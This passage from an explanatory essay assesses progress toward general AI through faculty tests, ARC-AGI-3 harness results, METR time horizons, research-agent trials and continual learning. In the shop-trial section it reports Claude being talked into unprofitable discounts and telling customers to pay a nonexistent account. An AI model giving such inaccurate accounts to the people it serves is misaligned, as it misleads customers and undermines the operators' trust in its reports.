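Processes that share a workspace may still be badly organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". Knowledge is fractured if a network stores one idea as several disconnected pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. A model with fractured arithmetic might add prices by one process and distances by another, so training could correct how it adds prices without correcting how it adds distances. If its arithmetic were also entangled with its tone, training it to be more polite could make its arithmetic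 worse.

The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing the images they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the conventional way to draw almost identical pictures. But in a bred network that drew a skull, changing one number could open the mouth without changing the rest of the face. Similar changes to the conventional network distorted the whole picture.

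This shows that two networks can produce the same output with very different internal organisation. It is weak evidence about language models, because representing a mouth separately helps little in learning one picture but much more in predicting millions of texts about mouths, faces and skulls.

The experiments on Claude only partly fit the hypothesis. One representation of France served questions about its capital, language and continent, which is the opposite of fracture. The Spanish passage looks more like fracture, since after the swap the model named the wrong language when asked but kept writing in the right one. It must have held the information in at least two forms, and the swap changed only one.

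However, people can have similar divisions. Gurnee and colleagues compare their results with blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage can guess where an object is but report that they can't see it. A general mind can therefore have some duplication. Duplication is a problem for general ability when correcting an error in one situation leaves the same error in others.

### Language and thought

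Alternatively, a language model may have mastered language but not the thinking that people use it for. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum, 2023) distinguishes formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. Choosing "are" rather than "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" requires formal competence. Someone who reads that sentence and works out whether the cabinet can be opened is using functional competence.

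The distinction comes from neuroscience. The two kinds of competence rely on different mechanisms in the human brain. For example, some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had surprisingly good formal competence but were inconsistent at functional tasks, which often required special training or outside tools. They suggested that a model might need separate mechanisms to master both.

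Part of that assessment is now out of date. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' mathematics and programming, and GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. But the improvement came largely from the special training and tools that Mahowald and colleagues had mentioned. It therefore does not refute the distinction, and it is still a mistake to infer good reasoning from good grammar.

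It is less clear whether the two kinds of competence are separate inside a model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) searched five models for the smallest part of the network that could do each of ten tasks. The parts for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, as one would expect if the two were separate. But the parts for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another, so the researchers did not find a single language system like the one in the brain. A part that did one formal task could sometimes do another, which is some evidence of shared mechanisms.

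*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to separating language from thought so sharply, even in people. Language and thought may use different parts of an adult's brain and still have developed together, with language shaping how a child learns to think. If so, their separation in the adult brain is a poor reason to expect a model to reason better when its language is kept separate from its reasoning.

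When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions of fact almost as well as before, but it failed at multi-step reasoning and its translations and sonnets got worse. The clearer division in this model is therefore between routine processing, which can include recalling a fact, and the flexible use of information, which can include writing a poem, rather than between language and thought.

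## How do AI systems compare with people, faculty by faculty?

A general factor across models means that a model that scores well on one test tends to score well on others, but all the models could still lack an ability that every person has. To find such gaps, researchers have to test each faculty separately and compare the results with people's. Psychologists already had tests for this, but Krakauer observes that AI researchers debated general intelligence largely without referring to them. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on tests of this kind.

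### A test built on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analyses of people's scores on mental tests.

CHC arranges abilities in three layers, with the general factor at the top. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, processing what one sees, and working quickly. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out a hidden rule. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, from a version of the theory by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. By the 2000s, publishers had revised nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests to follow CHC, at least implicitly.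 Some psychologists criticize the theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, refer readers to them.

They adapted CHC's broad abilities into their ten faculties, each worth 10 points.

| Faculty | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
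| Mathematics | Work out the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities using only direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after two days' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
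| Vision | Say which flat pattern can't fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, including seven in reasoning and six each in mathematics and hearing. It gained none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Of the 43 points it still lacked, ten were for memory storage and 16 were for vision, hearing, and holding sounds and images in working memory. GPT-5 scored close to full marks in several faculties when working with text alone.

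The test is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best materials available. Many of the points depend on passing a threshold. To earn full marks for arithmetic, a model must solve more than 95% of a set of school word problems, and graders must check that it hasn't memorised them. To earn the four points for not making things up, it must answer a set of factual questions without searching the web and give false answers to fewer than 5% of them. One sample question asks how Napoleon won a South African campaign that never took place.

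GPT-5 earned none of those four points. A model that cut its rate of false answers from 40% to 10% would also earn none, so a system can become much more reliable without changing its total.

### Why GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories

In one storage task, the tester introduces the model to several fictional people, each with details such as an age, job and hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester asks which one is the botanist. In other tasks, the model has to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story or keep using a comma style that the user asked for a week earlier.

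The recall must be tested in a new session, with tools such as web search turned off. Within one session, a model can usually look back at everything the user has written, so asking about the botanist there would test working memory instead. Using GPT-5 doesn't change its parameters, so nothing from the earlier session carries over to a new one unless the surrounding software saves and restores it.

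The zero therefore means that GPT-5 could not add to its knowledge after training. It does not mean that GPT-5 lost what it learned in training or forgets what a user said five minutes ago. The result also depends on whether the grader counts notes saved by a harness as part of the system.

### Models since GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its 57 points no longer measure the best AI systems. Epoch AI lists six later models that each set a new high on its Capabilities Index, from Gemini 3 Pro at 153 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. These models would probably earn more than 57 points, but a single index doesn't show which faculties improved.

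In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses those scores. Without a new assessment, it is unclear whether a 2026 system would still score zero for storing memories.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities of several newer AI systems with a different method. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates. The systems differed in level but had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition. Their weakest abilities included planning actions, choosing means to an end, and object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight). These newer systems were therefore still uneven, though the estimates cannot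 be converted into points on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

### When an average hides a failure

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati objects to the plain average behind the total of 57 out of 100 because it assumes compensability, meaning that strength in one faculty can make up for weakness in another. He argues that human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting memories. The weakest part of a complex machine can also limit the whole, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare current AI to an engine with defective parts.

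Fourati replaces the average with a family of generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Each s is a score between 0 and 1, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give the lowest scores more influence. The formula would divide by zero at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

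Suppose a system scores 90% in one faculty and 10% in another. Its average is 50%. Its geometric mean is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, which is 30%. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is 18%. A system that scored 50% in both faculties would get 50% by all three measures.

No single value of p is obviously right, so Fourati averages the results for all values from −1 to 1. He reports 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

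GPT-5's zero for storing memories creates a difficulty, because multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other scores are. Fourati therefore sets a floor of one in a million and uses that in place of the zero. For GPT-5's published scores of 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, the product is

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0000000073

The tenth root of this is about 0.15, or 15%. With a floor of 1% instead, the product is 10,000 times larger and the geometric mean is 39%. This table shows how much the floor matters, and what would happen if GPT-5 scored 30% for storing memories:

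| | Floor of one in a million | Floor of 1% | Storage raised to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 15% | 39% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | Nearly 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Fourati's combined score | 23% | 36% | 54% |

(Fourati's own figures for GPT-5 are slightly higher, with an average of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a combined score of 24%.)

The choice of floor therefore largely determines the geometric mean and strongly affects the combined score. Fourati describes the floor as the lowest ability the test can detect. But the smallest award for storing memories is one point out of ten, so by that description the floor should be nearer 10%. A 10% floor would make GPT-5's geometric mean 49%.

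The result also depends on how the test divides memory. McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on the combined faculty and had no zeros. Its geometric mean across the resulting nine faculties would have been 54%.

In one example, Fourati raises GPT-5's storage score to 30%. He considers the large improvement in the overall score a virtue of his measure, because it rewards work on the worst weakness. The example also shows that GPT-5's low overall score is mostly due to storage. With storage at 30%, its geometric mean is only six percentage points below its average, so its other scores are not especially uneven by this standard.

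Fourati also takes the geometric mean of the separate skills within each faculty, which lowers the results further. GPT-5 had full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling similar speech sounds apart, so its hearing score falls from 60% to about 1%. He concludes that 24% is an upper bound on its general competence. But these calculations use the same tiny number in place of zero, and it is hard to believe that a system that transcribes speech well has almost no hearing.

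As outside support, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, which were about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing.

Fourati's basic objection is still right, because an average of 57% hides a complete failure at something most people do every day. But his measure replaces one questionable assumption with several others. He recommends publishing more than one kind of average, while Hendrycks and colleagues recommend giving the whole profile, which is more informative because it shows which faculty failed.

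### Comparing systems with real people

Most people would score less than the full 100 points on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, who accept that 100 represents someone who has mastered every area they test. A system earns full marks for finding hidden rules in patterns only if it does at least as well as 90% of people. One way to earn the science points is to get the top grade on American exams designed to resemble university courses. Some of the visual tasks ask for a short video, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which nobody can produce without tools. Researchers would have to give the whole test to a sample of people to find out how far below 100 most would score.

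Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with people. Their Google DeepMind framework, published in March 2026, has three stages:

1. Researchers give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each of ten faculties. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't have trained the system on the answers, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.
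2. They give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults, who get the same instructions and may use the same tools.
3. For each faculty, they calculate what percentage of the people the system outperformed, along with the uncertainty in that figure.

A system that beats 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning would have a clear weakness, whatever its average. To match the typical person in the sample, it would have to reach the median in all ten faculties. This standard avoids Fourati's problem without needing a value of p or a floor, because a high score in one faculty can't make up for a score below the median in another.

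The framework also divides the mind differently. It includes attention and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. It separates learning from memory, so failing to take in a new fact is a different fault from taking it in and later forgetting it. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on a system's hardware and network connection, and they want researchers to measure it separately. Speed accounted for seven of GPT-5's 43 missing points, so whether it is counted could alone make a system look noticeably better or worse.

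So far the framework is mainly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrated it with profiles of imaginary systems. They also consider existing tests inadequate, especially for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* reports strong results for social cognition, one of these five faculties, so there is reason to treat those results cautiously until other tests confirm them.

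To get better tests, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest with Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and Google planned to announce the results on 1 June. An entrant who chose executive functions explains the motivation in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026): existing benchmarks often fail to separate recall from reasoning, so a high score may not show whether a model solved a new problem or recognised an old one.

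The contest was to design tests, so its results would not by themselves show how AI compares with people. Researchers would still have to give the winning tests to a representative sample of adults. Even then, Burnell and colleagues admit they would need more evidence about how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

### Do human faculties fit a machine?

CHC theory groups tasks because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, but machines may have a different pattern. The theory treats short-term memory as one broad ability. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and none with sound, so its total of four out of ten doesn't reflect either result. GPT-4 got full marks for writing, including essays, but none for simple tasks with letters, such as counting the r's in "raspberry". It processed text as tokens, so it did not receive the individual letters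 that a person sees.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In people, reasoning about unfamiliar patterns predicts performance on other mental tests well, but they warn that this may not hold for AI. They therefore give this kind of reasoning no more weight than any other faculty.

Because factor analysis relies on differences between people, it can also miss an ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree. Object permanence, for example, develops early in babies and is not among McGrew's 16 broad abilities, yet it was one of the weakest areas in the newer AI systems. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues covers this kind of ability only in part, for instance with questions about whether the events in a video are physically possible.

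Burnell and colleagues reduce the problem by also using laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal abilities that all healthy people share. They call their list a starting point and expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines. Machines may also have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers.

A more direct defence is that AGI is defined by comparison with people, so a list of human abilities is the right checklist even if a machine's abilities are organised differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that psychologists chose CHC's categories in advance, so a developer can't quietly drop those where its system does badly. But the paper also points out that covering many areas is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions.

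These replies justify using human faculties to judge whether a machine can do what people can, but not to explain why it fails. GPT-5's low score for working memory, for example, might lead an engineer to look for a fault in its memory, when its actual weakness was in handling sounds and images.

### How the weights affect the total

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their ten faculties equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would have scored 74 if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics had counted for 20 points each, with the other seven faculties sharing the remaining 40 equally. It would have scored 48.5 if those three had counted for five points each, with the other seven again sharing the rest equally.

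Similar choices arise within each faculty. Making a plan and quickly naming common objects are each worth one point, although planning is probably much more important for most jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that researchers should disclose such choices, even though the theory behind them is older than the dispute about AI.

Only a system with full marks in every faculty can score 100, whatever the weights, provided each is above zero. The same is true of Fourati's means. The choice of weights or mean affects how far a system appears to be from 100, so 57% is a poor estimate of how much of the work is done. Moving from 57 to 67 might take one new training method or ten years of research, depending on which points are missing.

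Burnell and colleagues don't need to weight the faculties against each other, because they require a system to reach the median in each one. They still have to decide how to combine the tasks within a faculty. For example, if easy memory tasks counted for more than hard ones, a system could rise above the median without any improvement in its memory.

### Intelligence without new memories

A history teacher who could no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury could still explain the causes of the First World War, follow a conversation and solve a puzzle, though by the next day she would have forgotten the conversation and the puzzle. She would score close to zero for storing memories, but hardly anyone would say she was no longer generally intelligent.

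If she had full marks in the other nine faculties, she would score 90 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. With Fourati's floor of one in a million, her geometric mean would be 25%, and her combined score would be about 38%. It seems wrong to say she has lost most of her general intelligence, which is a good reason to doubt that these measures capture what people ordinarily mean by the term.

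Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their standard for machines is to match a well-educated adult. The teacher no longer fully meets that standard, since she could not learn her new pupils' names or follow a change to the syllabus. This is a fair defence of including storage in the test, but it also means a system can fail the test and still be intelligent in a broad, ordinary sense.

Another reply is that GPT-5 may lack more than the teacher has lost. Burnell and colleagues note that people's ability to learn skills can be separate from their ability to learn facts. Someone with amnesia might therefore get better at a new physical task over several weeks without remembering the practice. GPT-5's parameters do not change with practice, so it starts every session with the same skills unless its harness has saved something useful.

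The example is therefore a good argument against treating a score of zero for storage as proof that a system has no general intelligence. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that the system lacks cohesive general intelligence, which requires abilities to work together in one lasting agent. The teacher has lost some of that cohesion too. She could still translate a letter in an afternoon, but she could not teach a class for a year without another person or very good notes to keep track of what had happened.

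## Do AI systems work as complete agents?

Tests of separate abilities can't show whether a system uses them together. A person starting an unfamiliar job has to look around, work out what matters, remember what happened earlier, plan, act and notice mistakes. Researchers have built several tests that require most of these abilities at once. In 2026, AI systems performed almost perfectly on one of these tests and clearly failed others.

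### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, introduced 135 small puzzle games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the aim, and so has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Apart from the easy opening levels, random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

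The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the system needed. If h is 10, a system that needs 20 actions gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises blind trial and error. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game is solvable by some people, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

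When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the second harness and its reasoning effort set to maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, so it was not winning by trying every option.

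This is strong evidence that one system can explore, form a model of its surroundings, choose a goal and plan, with each step using the results of the others. The main reservation is that in these games nothing moves until the player does, the same action always has the same effect, and every level has a definite solution.

Training on similar puzzles is another possible worry. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code from the foundation's earlier puzzles although the prompt never mentioned it, so those puzzles were probably well represented in its training data. The new private games are designed to differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder. ARC Prize reports no sign that Astra was prepared this way, but outsiders can't inspect the data OpenAI trained it on.

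### Is the agent the model, or the model with its harness?

Astra was the same model in both runs. What changed was how much of its earlier thinking it could still use at each move.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, it keeps the visible notes that the model chooses to write but drops the private reasoning behind them, so Astra retains only the thinking it wrote down. The Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, also keeps the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the history gets long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version.

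| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Oddly, low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness. Perhaps this is because a model that can't reason privately has to put its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

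OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded private reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. TNW adds that many news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

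Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the higher score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason not to rank companies by that score, but a weaker reason to deny that Astra can do the task, because a harness can contribute two very different things.

Some harnesses supply answers. ARC Prize built one with as much human intelligence in it as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3% on the public games. Another harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on a different game. The people who wrote the harnesses deserve much of the credit for such scores, and their work doesn't carry over to games they never saw.

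According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter is a memory that stores what the model itself has worked out and contains no strategy for the games. The human testers also remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter made the conditions for humans and the model more alike in this respect. The 99.9% score is therefore the better measure of what Astra can do as an agent, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

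Without any harness, Astra could not see the results of its moves, so some of the harness has to count as part of the agent. It seems reasonable to include whatever stores and returns the system's own work, and to exclude solutions that people wrote for the test. But this gives Astra only short-term continuity. The benchmark scores each game separately, so it doesn't show whether playing one game improves the system's play in the next.

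### Longer work on a computer

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer. The original OSWorld, from 2024, had 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model at the time completed about 12%. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The two versions have different tasks, so Astra's score can't be compared directly with the earlier human result and doesn't show that Astra has reached human level.

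METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a system usually fails. Skilled people first do the tasks, most of which are in software. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Someone who gives up after eight hours doesn't affect the result, so very hard tasks may count as shorter than they are.

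METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/H)ᵏ), where t is the length of the task, H is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, for example, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

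In its January 2026 update, METR estimated a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The horizon doubled about every seven months for years, and more recently has doubled about every four.

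The curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As a result, the curve overstates some of the earlier progress. This matters less for recent models, because the assumption holds fairly well beyond 30 minutes.

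Agents that can complete long test tasks may not be able to complete equally long tasks in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed its staff's research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them. Based on these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real research was at most a few hours in October, although METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a rival's model in the spring.

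In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as evidence that METR's chart, and the forecasts that extend it, badly overstate what agents can do. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. The comparison is imprecise, since the models and tasks differ and OpenAI only estimated how long its tasks would take a person, but the gap is too large to ignore. The same figures show that success on real tasks at least doubled in seven months, so they give little support to the view that progress is confined to benchmarks.

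### Work that a computer can't mark

The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human judges compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old and predates every model in the September comparisons, so it is a poor guide to current systems. It does show how badly agents could do at ordinary paid work when models were already earning high marks in exams.

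Research is harder still, because researchers must also decide what would count as success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two good AI papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for computing. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

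Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who addressed this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

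The agents failed mainly in judgement. One planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In this study, AI was much better at finding serious faults than at deciding what to do about them. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough and identified many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, but the agents added caveats when they needed a new approach.

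Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and found nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model or one piece of software. They haven't yet reported a test of Astra.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, some abilities are still improving exponentially on a set of tasks that now includes much longer and more open-ended ones. But when METR asked models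 to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks, because no software can check whether a research idea is worth a month's work.

### A shop and a household

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices, answered customers and kept notes on its cash and stock, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. At one point it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

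Newer models did better later that year, and the shop mostly stopped selling at a loss. Anthropic gave much of the credit to better tools and fixed procedures, such as requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before it quoted a customer. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. The trial had no human shopkeeper for comparison, so it is a case study rather than a measurement. But few of Claude's mistakes came from a lack of knowledge, and a model that can explain profit margins may still let a customer talk it out of making a profit.

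Household chores also require an AI system to control a body, or at least a simulated one. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, which researchers at Stanford University organised in 2025, set 50 chores in realistic virtual homes, such as cooking hot dogs and putting away Halloween decorations. A robot has to find things, carry them between rooms, open doors and use both hands, sometimes for many minutes. Unlike a turn-based game, the chores have no pause between moves, and even a good plan can fail if the robot drops something. People controlling the same virtual robot recorded 10,000 successful demonstrations, so the robot was physically capable of every chore. The winning program, which had learned from those demonstrations, scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores.

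### Learning from experience

An employee gets better at a job by doing it, but most deployed language models, like GPT-5, don't change with use. Developers have good reasons for this. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so if developers updated it after every conversation, private information could pass from one user to another, and anyone could try to teach it something false. New training can also overwrite old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and each update could undo behaviour that the developer had tested for safety.

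Developers therefore try to supply learning in other ways. The simplest is to use a long context, so that the model's input can include everything that has happened so far. A model can pick up a new rule from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. But the space eventually runs out, and OpenAI says performance can suffer slightly even before then. Compaction makes room by summarising, although the system has to select what to keep before it is clear what will be needed.

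A harness can store an agent's notes for weeks. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. It invented similar shorthand for rules and plans. However, a wrong note will mislead the agent each time it reads it. Karten's *Continual Harness* addresses this by attaching a confidence level to every entry, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule that the agent has confirmed repeatedly. The harness also reviews its memory whenever the agent loses a game or finishes a level. Notes suit facts and explicit rules better than skills, which are hard to write down.

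Changing a network's parameters comes closest to what people mean by learning. The winning entries in ARC Prize's recent competitions did this through test-time training, in which a program briefly trains its network on a new puzzle's examples and variations of them before answering. In 2024 the method scored 53.5% on the foundation's first set of puzzles. In 2025 an entry using it with a small network of four billion parameters won the competition on the harder second set, with 24%. This training adapts a program to a single puzzle, which is different from building up knowledge over years of work.

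Two other projects tried to make the changes last. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model to write its own study material from a passage and then update its parameters using that material. The model could then answer 47% of questions about the passage without seeing the text, up from about 33% before it read the passage. But when it studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

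*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) reduced the forgetting. A copy of the model that can see a worked example acts as the teacher, and the model learns to respond in the same way without the example. Because the two are nearly identical, the training changes little besides the new skill. The model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is encouraging, but it was a laboratory test with far fewer skills than a person picks up in a year at work.

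The most impressive results so far, including Astra's, have therefore come from long contexts and notes. Lasting changes to the parameters have produced the most humanlike learning, but on a much smaller scale. No published result yet shows one system doing both over months of varied work.

### Do models pursue consistent goals?

A complete agent also needs goals that stay fairly stable, or its abilities will pull in different directions. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving an animal, and checked whether a single scale of values could explain all the choices. It gave each outcome X an average value μ and a spread σ, so that

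chance of choosing X over Y = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y)/√(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If X is worth one unit more than Y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose X about 76% of the time.

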